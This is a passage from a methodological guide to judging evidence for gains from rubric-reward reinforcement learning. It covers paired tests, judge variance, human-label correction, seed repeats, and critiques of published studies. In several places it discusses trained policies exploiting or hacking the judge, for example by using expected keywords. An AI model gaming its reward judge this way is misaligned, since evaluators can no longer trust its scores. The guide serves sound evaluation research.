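| Choice of tasks | Yes | Giving both policies the same tasks |
| The policy's sampling | Yes, since each task brings a new response | Several responses per task |
| The judge | Only its inconsistency from one verdict to the next, not a consistent liking for one policy | More judges, or human labels |
| The training run | No | More training runs |

A test with 10,000 tasks can measure very precisely how one judge scores one trained policy without showing whether another judge would score it similarly or whether a second training run would work as well.

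### A test with 40 tasks

Suppose a policy solves 4 of 40 tasks before training and 11 after, as in Mehta and colleagues' held-out test. The gain is 17.5 percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.085$$

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1 to 34 points. Training may have barely helped or may have more than quadrupled the success rate.

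Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that success rates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the count is as small as 4. Fisher's exact test doesn't assume this, and it gives a p-value of 0.083 for the same counts. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that bell-curve error bars are usually far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. A policy that solves 0 of 40 tasks even gets an error bar of zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0 to 9% for that policy. For 4 of 40 it runs from 4 to 23%, while the bell-curve formula gives 1 to 19%.

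The calculation also ignores that both policies attempted the same 40 tasks. A paired test, such as the sign test, accounts for this. The sign test uses only the tasks where the result changed, and treats each one as a coin toss between a gain and a loss. Its p-value can therefore differ even when the untrained policy solves 4 tasks and the trained policy solves 11 in both cases. If the trained policy solves 7 new tasks and loses none, the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or 0.016. If it solves 9 new tasks and loses 2, the p-value is 0.065.

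| Newly solved | No longer solved | Sign test, p | Mid-p version | 95% interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 4 to 30 points |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 2 to 31 points |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 1 to 33 points |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 | 0.057 | −1 to 34 points |
| 11 | 4 | 0.118 | 0.077 | −2 to 35 points |

A reader who knows only the totals can't tell which row applies, so evaluators should publish the result for every task.

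The ordinary sign test is slightly too cautious with so few changes. The mid-p version corrects for this by counting only half the probability of the exact result observed. With 9 gains and 2 losses, the ordinary test gives a p-value above 0.05 and the mid-p test gives one below it, so the evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations of many such methods on samples of 15 to 100 items. For pass/fail results, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate, the mid-p test for a paired comparison, and the Bonett–Price interval for the size of a paired gain. The last column of the table uses Bonett–Price, which adds two imaginary tasks to the data, one gained and one lost.

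Arawjo advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 tasks. This popular method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks. On paired pass/fail data, all the bootstrap methods tested produced intervals that missed the true difference too often, even with 100 tasks.

### How many tasks a smaller gain needs

An evaluator can estimate the size of the test in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from success rate $p_1$ to $p_2$, each policy needs roughly

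$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

tasks if the comparison is unpaired. From a base of 50%, that is about 390 tasks per policy for a 10-point gain and 1,570 for a 5-point gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks. With 40 tasks per policy, only a gain of about 30 points would be reliably detectable.

Pairing lowers these numbers because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference on many benchmarks. With half the variance, a paired test needs about 195 tasks to detect a 10-point gain from 50%, and about 785 to detect a 5-point gain. The reduction may be greater for a policy before and after training, since the two versions are more alike than most pairs of models.

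Generating several responses per task helps too. Wang splits the variance into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from the policy's sampling. With $n$ tasks and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{sampling}}}{K}\right)$$

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one response per problem. Pairing the models' results by problem lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging over responses to each problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes much of the variation between problems and averaging removes the sampling noise that remains. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints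 raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

Collecting more responses per task can't make up for a narrow set of tasks. Although 100 responses on each of 40 tasks give a precise estimate of performance on those tasks, the estimate for new tasks is still rough.

Many of these methods go back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is still a good starting point. Its correction for related questions matters for rubrics because the criteria for one response are also related. A response that answers the wrong question will probably fail most of them. With $m$ criteria per response and a correlation of $\rho$ between verdicts on the same response, the number of verdicts overstates the evidence by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 100 responses with ten criteria each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 verdicts are worth about 270 independent ones.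 The simplest remedy is to compute one score per prompt and compare the two policies prompt by prompt.

### A second judge on 81 prompts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared policies this way in *Autorubric*, and their result illustrates how little we can learn about the judge from a small test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts with complex instructions and about seven expert-written criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the reward and graded responses to 81 other prompts every five steps. Their average score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, the best of ten checkpoints. The responses were also a third shorter by then, so padding probably doesn't explain the gain. By step 45, the score had fallen to 0.629.

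Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether the gain depended on the judge by having GPT-5.4-mini grade new responses from the untrained policy and the step-25 policy.

| | Gemini 3 Flash, original responses | GPT-5.4-mini, new responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained policy | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Trained policy | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | +0.039 | +0.023 |
| p-value (paired Wilcoxon test) | 0.032 | 0.243 |
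| Responses with a perfect score | 21, then 30 | 25, then 26 |

In GPT-5.4-mini's grading, 25 prompts improved, 38 stayed the same and 18 got worse. A sign test on the 43 that changed gives a p-value of about 0.36.

The experiment can't show that about 40% of the original gain came from exploiting Gemini's mistakes, because the responses changed along with the judge. The trained policy's average is the same in both columns, and the gain shrank only because the untrained policy scored higher the second time. GPT-5.4-mini may grade the untrained policy more generously than Gemini did, or that policy's new responses may have been better by chance. Selection could also explain some of the change, since Rao and Callison-Burch had chosen step 25 for its high score on these same prompts, and new responses wouldn't repeat any luck in that score.

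The two gains are also too imprecise to tell apart. The reported effect sizes imply 95% intervals of about 0.01 to 0.08 for the gain measured by Gemini and −0.02 to 0.06 for the gain measured by GPT-5.4-mini, so each interval contains the other judge's estimate. Because of this imprecision, the p-value of 0.243 is not evidence that the gain disappeared. A test would need about 465 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.023.

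The remaining evidence of a real improvement is weak. A judge that had no part in the reward also scored the trained policy higher. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program grades, the policy did no worse on eight of nine types of instruction, although the overall change was not significant (p = 0.28). Rao and Callison-Burch call the second judge's result inconclusive. A more informative check would have been inexpensive. If GPT-5.4-mini had graded the original 162 responses, any change in the gain would have come from the judge alone. If Gemini had also graded the new responses, the difference from its first result would have shown how much the responses vary by chance.

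### Why more tasks can't replace more judges

With thousands of prompts, the intervals in that experiment would have been much narrower, but a difference between the two judges could have remained. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this kind of difference with about 350,000 verdicts. Nine judges rated 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) from 0 to 5, three times per response, on questions from several benchmarks. The error variance of a system's average score, when the aim is to compare it with others on the same questions and judges, is

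$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_j}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tasks, $n_j$ the number of judges and $n_r$ the number of times each judge grades a response. The term with $\sigma_{si}^2$ arises because some systems are better at particular tasks. The term with $\sigma_{sij}^2$ covers a judge's reaction to one system on one task, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the judge's inconsistency when it grades the same response again.

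The remaining term, $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$, reflects how judges differ in scoring particular systems. If a judge scores one system slightly too high on every task because of its style, the average is too high by the same amount over ten tasks or 10,000, so only more judges can reduce this term. A judge's general strictness isn't in the formula because it cancels when systems are compared.

The smallest difference between two systems that can be distinguished from this error is about $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$. With one judge on questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chat benchmark, this difference is 0.63 points for 30 tasks and 0.54 for 80. Anand's variance estimates imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited tasks. Adding a second judge to the original 30 tasks lowers it to about 0.48, roughly the same reduction as using unlimited tasks with one judge.

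Anand also calculates how much of the variation in average scores reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited tasks, this share has a ceiling:

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems. By convention, researchers want a share of at least 0.8. The ceiling depends on which judges count as candidates. The full panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, so Anand treats the six current models as the main result.

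| Source of the tasks | Detectable difference (30 tasks, one of nine judges) | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Tasks chosen to separate systems | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 |

The last column assumes 30 tasks and three gradings by each judge. With the nine judges, no set of tasks could reach 0.8 under a single judge, but with the six current judges, every set except MT-Bench can.

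With the benchmarks' usual numbers of tasks, the smallest detectable differences range from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers, and their median was 0.28. The comparison is rough because most of those papers used other benchmarks, but all 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's threshold of 0.54.

The ceiling depends heavily on the scoring method. When Anand used MT-Bench's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched data rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The ceiling almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of rating each one. It was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000) when one of the answers always came from the same baseline model. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of the interval is above every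 ceiling for the ratings.

When judges compare pairs, they favour whichever answer comes first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, though the advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. Evaluators therefore need to show every pair in both orders. They also need enough tasks, since one judge with 500 tasks can detect a difference in win rate only if it is about 10 points or more. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is also stronger when judges compare pairs.

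These figures don't transfer directly to a rubric-trained policy. Anand's judges gave one overall rating, and lists of yes-or-no criteria may reduce the bias specific to each judge. The two versions of a policy are also more alike than most of the 42 systems, so some of that bias will cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. On the other hand, the formula assumes that judges are drawn at random. The training judge isn't, because the policy has learned what that judge scores highly, and closely related judges may have the same bias. Averaging over several such judges would make the estimate more stable but not more accurate.

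#### Spending a grading budget

On MT-Bench, Anand's best allocation of 120 judge calls was four judges grading 30 tasks each. For 360 calls, it was six judges grading 60 tasks each. Each judge should grade a response only once, however many calls are available, because a repeat grading reduces only the error from that judge's inconsistency. Using that call on a new judge or a new task reduces several sources of error at once.

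Repeating a judge doesn't reveal its bias either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose repeat verdicts agreed almost perfectly (above 0.95) although both strongly favoured answers in one position. Repeats can also make judges look more consistent than they are if the verdicts aren't new. In Anand's study, the judges looked perfectly consistent at first because the service that ran them returned stored copies of earlier verdicts for 99.8% of the repeats.

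Error bars from resampling only the tasks also leave out the variation due to the choice of judge. In Anand's data, they were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. An evaluator with one held-out judge can still report such an interval for a claim about that judge's scores, but a claim about quality needs more judges or human raters.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people grade a random sample of the same responses, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and remove them from the average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the judge's two error rates. Let $p$ be the share of criteria that the judge accepts, $a$ the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly accepts, and $r$ the share of met criteria that it wrongly rejects. The corrected share is

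$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - r}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 50% of criteria before training and 64% after, with $a$ at 20% and $r$ at 10%. The corrected scores are 43% and 63%, a gain of 20 points. The measured gain is only 14 points because random errors shrink real differences. But if training has taught the policy to fool the judge and raised $a$ to 35%, the corrected score after training is 53% and the gain is 10 points. The labels must therefore come from the policy both before and after training.

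A simpler method is to add the average difference between the human and judge scores in the sample to the judge's overall average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies a refined version of it to the common statistical tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \text{judge} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (\text{human} - \text{judge})$$

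The correction is itself an estimate. If the judge is wrong on 16% of criteria, the human-minus-judge difference has a standard deviation of about 0.4. With 50 human labels per policy, each on a different response, the standard error of the correction is 5.7 points for one policy and 8 points for the gain. The 95% interval for the gain is then at least ±16 points, however many responses the judge grades, so a corrected interval that leaves this uncertainty out is much too narrow. Narrowing the full interval to ±5 points would take about 490 labels per policy, or fewer if the judge makes similar errors on both policies' answers to the same prompt.

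#### What the judge adds to the human labels

The judge's scores still add something. If $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores, $n$ human labels combined with $N$ judge scores are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

human labels on their own. With 50 labels and 1,000 judge scores, a judge with $\rho^2$ of 0.4 brings the total to about 81. One with 0.6 brings it to 116, and one with 0.2 to only 62. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

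Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per policy and never fewer than 15. The evaluator should pick the examples to label at random and have people grade both policies' responses to the same prompts. These examples must not have been used to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge will make unusually few mistakes on those that were.

The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests produced the most false findings when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually describe as almost perfect. The likely reason is that a consistent judge adds less noise, which makes small differences easier to detect, including those caused by its own bias. More data makes this problem worse. Suppose training changed nothing, but the judge's bias adds 3 percentage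 points to the trained policy's pass rate of about 50%. With 1,000 independent responses per policy, the false gain is 1.3 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. With 10,000, it is more than 4 standard errors, which is highly significant.

A bias can also hide an improvement. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, new instructions made an assistant's writing better and shorter, but the judge gave longer answers higher scores. The judge's scores showed almost no difference between the two versions (−0.08 on a 25-point scale). Correcting them with 15 human labels per version gave a gain of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83.

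All of this assumes the human labels are correct. If they aren't, the error rates measure how often the judge agrees with a particular annotator, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, and the annotator's mistakes carry over into the corrected score.

### Repeating the training run

One training run can show that a particular policy improved, but it takes several to show that the training method reliably improves policies, since the same recipe produces a different policy with a different random seed (the number that sets the order of the data and other random choices). Most experiments on rubric rewards have only one run per condition. When Yang and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, the gain appeared in only one of the two runs.

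If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two methods with 80% power takes roughly

$$R \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each method. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, reports a $\sigma$ of about 5 points. At that level, a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99, which almost nobody can afford.

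How much scores vary between seeds depends heavily on the set-up. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model on worked examples in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. Other studies have found much less variation. *DAGent* (2026) used three seeds for each version of its research agent. The standard deviations for its main method were below 1.6 points, and the method stayed ahead of ordinary GRPO with every seed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on programming problems, found variation of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and less than 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

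| Study | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method to detect 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verma | about 5 | 44 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 | 34 |
| *DAGent* | below 1.6 | 5 or fewer |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, smaller model | 0.7–1.0 | 2 or fewer |

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when it gives fewer than about five, because nobody can estimate $\sigma$ well from so few. None of these studies used rubric rewards, so a developer should measure the variation directly, for example by training the baseline several times before testing anything new.

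When readers compare two judges as sources of reward, the spread between repeated training runs matters as much as the gap in scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rubric score of 0.643 for a policy trained with a small judge and 0.594 for one trained with a larger judge. Two single runs would rarely end up 4.9 points apart by chance if repeated runs differ by 1 point, but would do so about half the time if they differ by 5.

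Adding a third training run narrows the uncertainty far more than adding a sixth. The 95% interval for a method's average score extends about 9 standard deviations either side with two runs, 2.5 with three and 1.2 with five. *CRAX* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks, where the interval shrank from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. It also warns that a few seeds can make the variation look smaller than it is, because they may not include an occasional bad run.

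Which training method wins can depend on the measure as well as the seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a modified training method with ordinary GRPO on competition maths problems. When scored on single attempts, the modified method won by 1.0 points with the main experiment's seed but lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two others. When a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded, the modified method won with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

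Changing only the seed misses some of the variation between runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used eight seeds with each of three separate draws of training data, and the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The choice of data and other differences between runs mattered more. A repeat with a new seed and new training prompts therefore tests the method better than one that reuses the same prompts in a different order.

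Some of the apparent difference between runs may also come from the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) grouped training prompts by how often a model solved them and compared the groups across seeds. Generating new responses from one fixed model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between separately trained models. Evaluating one checkpoint twice shows how much of the spread between runs would disappear with more responses per task.

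With several runs, the evaluator should calculate one gain per run and analyse those gains. Three runs on 500 tasks don't give 1,500 independent results, because the same random variation in training affects all 500 results from a run. Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and the choice of tasks and responses adds a standard error of 1.5 points. With one run, the total standard error is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2}$, or 2.5 points. Using four times as many tasks lowers it only to 2.1, while doing four training runs and evaluating them on the original tasks lowers it to 1.8.

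## Run the evaluation and state what it shows

The office-agent study by Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, is a good example of these precautions used together. The researchers kept the tasks, graders and scores of five outside benchmarks out of almost every training decision and disclosed the main exceptions.

### The Surge AI study

A typical task needs several programs, such as a browser, a spreadsheet reader and a calendar, and a successful attempt takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. Mehta and colleagues began with 430 tasks and dropped 27 that depended on rate-limited outside services or ran inconsistently. That left 363 for training and 40 for the internal holdout.

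The base model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, solved so few of the training tasks that pass-or-fail rewards gave it little to learn from. Mehta and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks, using the share of criteria met as the reward. Attempts that met fewer than half of the criteria had a minimum reward for effort: 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. An agent could therefore earn 0.40 without meeting any criteria.

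| Test (one attempt per task) | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal holdout, 40 tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (office and everyday tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

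Leaving aside the holdout, which only checks the pipeline, the gains average 5.4 points.

Mehta and colleagues report no intervals, partly because they lacked the paired results for some benchmarks. They compared the two models on 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so if the two scores were independent, a rough 95% interval for the 5.8-point gain would be 1.5 to 10 points. Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so its 2.8-point gain is two or three tasks and could easily be chance. All five gains come from the same trained model, so they aren't independent confirmations.

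### How separate the benchmarks were

Toolathlon is the least independent of the five. It shares tool software with the training tasks and influenced the choice of base model, and it also influenced the choice of the teacher, Kimi K2.6. The choice of teacher is the bigger problem, because a student that imitates Kimi may pick up whatever made Kimi good at Toolathlon. The largest outside gain is on Toolathlon, as one would expect if these links helped. The other four gains still average 4.4 points.

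In a blog post published before the paper, Surge AI wrote that it had not used the outside benchmarks during training "in any form". This may be literally true, since the choice of base model and teacher came before training, but a reader of the post alone would think the benchmarks were more separate from the model's development than they were.

The reward for effort also makes the Toolathlon result harder to interpret. In an earlier evaluation, the base model completed none of Toolathlon's Office tasks and the trained model completed 16.5%. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from a greater tendency to attempt and finish tasks, which the reward directly encouraged. They didn't train a version without the effort reward.

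The results also don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. According to the blog post, Surge AI tested models trained by imitation alone and by reinforcement learning alone, but the paper gives scores only for the combination. A policy has much less opportunity to exploit a grader when it is trained by imitation. If most of the gain came from imitation, the study would be weak evidence that gains from reinforcement learning carry over to outside tests.

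To find out what the model had learned, Mehta and colleagues compared the two models' attempts, mostly on tasks that the base model failed and the trained model solved. In one of these, the base model inverted a conversion rate and got values above 100%, while the trained model identified which event came first and divided correctly. Such pairs make the trained model look more careful because they leave out the tasks where the base model did better. The counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks don't have this problem. After training, the share of attempts that ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112. This is good evidence that the model's working habits changed, even on a kind of task absent from the training collection.

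The study includes only one training run, so it supports the claim that this particular model does better than its base on several kinds of work that its training did not target.

### The order of work

Most of the steps below also appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators by NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union.

The first step is a written plan that fixes the claim, the comparison and the analysis. The plan might specify comparing the step-400 policy with the untrained one on 1,000 new conversations, with a named judge, one answer per conversation and the average paired difference as the main result. It should also settle how to count unreadable verdicts and how large a gain would matter. NAAIMES recommends drafting the results report before work on the model begins. A draft with blanks for the numbers makes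 it harder to change the question after seeing the results.

NAAIMES also recommends using separate tasks for exploration, tuning and the final result and, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20–30% of them for the final result. That is usually too small a share for a rubric-trained policy. With 500 prompts, it leaves 100 to 150 for the final result, too few to detect a small gain reliably, and there is little left to tune once training is over.

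The next step is to choose a checkpoint without using the final test, freeze it, and record the exact file. Using the checkpoint from the last training step is the simplest rule, but it can pick a poor policy. When Mehta and colleagues continued training for a second and third pass through their tasks, the model got worse.

The base and trained models should then run under the same conditions, with the same tools, time limits, length limits and serving software. Prompts are a partial exception. NAAIMES holds that grading should always be identical, but that a model may need its own prompt to show what it can do. Comparisons with other companies' models need the same care. Surge AI reported in a post that its trained model came within about a point of GPT-5.5 on Toolathlon, but it had run GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort. The post notes that GPT-5.5's official score at a higher setting is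 55.6%, compared with 31.8% for the trained model.

A small trial run takes little compute and catches many mistakes. If the base model scores far below its published result, the set-up is probably at fault. Saving every output and verdict is also essential. In an earlier evaluation with four attempts per task, Mehta and colleagues recorded scores of 15.9% and 37.2% on the 40 held-out tasks. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, and without the raw results the researchers could no longer establish exactly what the scores measured.

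The grader should not know which model wrote which output. The evaluator can put both models' outputs in one shuffled file under random codes, remove model names and file paths, and open the key linking codes to models only after the grades are final. Shuffling helps even with a language-model judge, because an unannounced change to the judge during grading will then affect both models about equally. Blinding is rarely complete. For example, if training has made the answers twice as long, human graders will soon guess which ones came from the newly trained model.

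Someone should read a sample of the outputs before anyone opens the key. Another language model can scan the rest for suspicious behaviour, as long as people also check a sample of its findings.

Finally, the report should include every benchmark that was run. Suppose training changed nothing and a developer tries ten unrelated benchmarks, each as likely to go up as down. There is a 62% chance that at least five will go up, and a paper that presents only those that did will appear to show consistent improvement. Mehta and colleagues report all three benchmarks from the blog post and two more. They also disclose that two parts of BFCL-V4 got slightly worse, including the one on hallucination, and that the τ²-Bench result comes from an earlier evaluation than the rest.

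### Claims in order of strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The policy earns a higher reward on new tasks | The training judge grades the untrained and trained policies on tasks kept out of training |
| The gain is not peculiar to the training judge | An unrelated judge, with no part in training or selection, regrades the same answers |
| The policy also does better by other criteria | A separate benchmark with its own tasks, rubric and unrelated judge shows a gain larger than its uncertainty |
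| The policy's work is better | Programs check the outcomes or experts grade blind, and someone reads the outputs |
| The training method reliably makes policies better | Independent measures of this kind show gains across several complete training runs, compared with repeated runs of the baseline method |

The order is rough, because a study can have good evidence of better work in a narrow area and only weak evidence about the broader quality it was meant to improve.

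#### Rubric-Grounded RL

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that a larger model had written from scientific and technical documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, received the source passage, but the policy did not. On held-out questions, the average reward was 26.1% for the base model, 41.8% for a model trained on example answers and 71.7% for the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

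The test set has about 15,000 questions, so a gain of 45.6 points can't be chance. The gain supports the first claim in the table, that the policy earns a higher reward on new tasks. It can't support the second, because GPT-OSS-20B supplied both the reward and the test scores. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't rule out the policy hacking the judge. For example, the judge's prompt lists expected keywords for each criterion, so the policy might score higher by using likely technical terms, whether or not it uses them correctly. The trained model also scored nearly as high as GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that wrote the rubrics. Specialised training alone may explain this, but such a high score is a good reason to read the answers.

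The study also includes results from tests scored against answer keys, so no judge could inflate them. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 2.8 on the harder MATH, and by 8.7 and 8.1 on the science tests GPQA Main and GPQA Diamond. The GPQA questions have four choices, and the base model got 25% and 24% right, no better than guessing. Some of the gain could therefore come from answers that the scoring script reads more easily. Comparing the base model's result with its developer's published score would help check this. The improvement is encouraging, but it comes from one training run, and these tests measure short, definite answers. It is still unclear how much better the policy explains a scientific document.

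#### RubricEM

Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *RubricEM*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes research reports, using Gemini 3 Flash as the training judge. They tested the agent before and after reinforcement learning on four outside benchmarks, each with its own criteria.

| Benchmark | Judge | Before | After | OpenAI Deep Research |
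| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | GPT-4-based | 39.0 | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-4-based | 71.8 | 74.5 | 79.2 |
| DeepResearchBench | Gemini | 43.0 | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| ResearchRubrics | Not named | 42.8 | 50.3 | 59.7 |

The scores also rise with GPT-4-based judges, so the gain isn't limited to Gemini judges. This supports the claim that the policy does better by other criteria, though the study gives no confidence intervals. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues note that experts have validated the benchmarks' grading, though only on other systems' answers.

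The comparison with OpenAI's agent is weaker evidence. RubricEM wins only on DeepResearchBench, by 0.9 points, and the judge there comes from the same family as the training judge and the model RubricEM was first trained to imitate. Bias towards Gemini-style reports could explain that lead. But the Gemini judge gave Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search only 44.4, less than it gave OpenAI's agent, so its scores don't favour every Gemini report.

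Hardware failures ended the training run after step 1,432, and the results come from the last stable checkpoint, at step 1,400. Checkpoint selection is less of a concern than usual because the failures acted much like a fixed stopping rule.

The run took 10,368 GPU-hours over 20 days, which helps explain why few groups repeat one. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues compared four versions of the training method using shorter runs of 600 steps, each on 16 GPUs for about eight days. Their full method did best, but they ran each version only once.

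#### When only part of a claim holds up

An experiment can support a modest claim without supporting a stronger one. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch also used feedback from a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to improve the instructions for a small model that reviews papers. They did no reinforcement learning, but Gemini 3 Flash in effect served as the training judge.

| Instructions | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini, new reviews |
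| --- | --- | --- |
| One line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Revised from Gemini's feedback | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Both judges scored the revised instructions far above the one-line version. Gemini scored them slightly above the expert's instructions, and GPT-5.4-mini scored them slightly below. Neither small difference is strong evidence, because the intervals overlap and the reviews changed along with the judge. The evaluation gives good support for the claim that the revised instructions are better than one line of instructions, but not for the claim that they are better than an expert's.

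### A checklist for readers

The questions in the table below apply to most papers that report a gain from rubric rewards. The example is an invented abstract:

> We train ClinicTalk-8B with reinforcement learning on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On 50 HealthBench conversations, our best checkpoint scores 52%, compared with 44% for the base model and a published 49% for a model ten times its size. We replace the official judge, GPT-4.1, with GPT-4.1-mini to save money. Our method reliably improves medical advice.

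| Question | ClinicTalk-8B |
| --- | --- |
| Does the comparison match the claim? | No. The claim is about a method, and the comparison is between one checkpoint and its base model. |
| Is the final judge independent of the training judge? | Only partly. It supplied no reward, but it comes from the same company and may share the training judge's errors. |
| Did the same judge grade every system on the same tasks? | Probably for the base model. The published 49% presumably comes from GPT-4.1 and the full benchmark. |
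| Could test scores have influenced training or selection? | Probably. "Best checkpoint" suggests that the authors chose it by its score on these 50 conversations. |
| Is the gain larger than its uncertainty? | Not clearly, with 50 conversations. |
| How many training runs were there? | Apparently one. |
| Is there evidence from experts, programs or reading the outputs? | None. |
| Have the authors reported every test they ran? | Unknown. They should also explain how they picked 50 conversations out of 5,000. |

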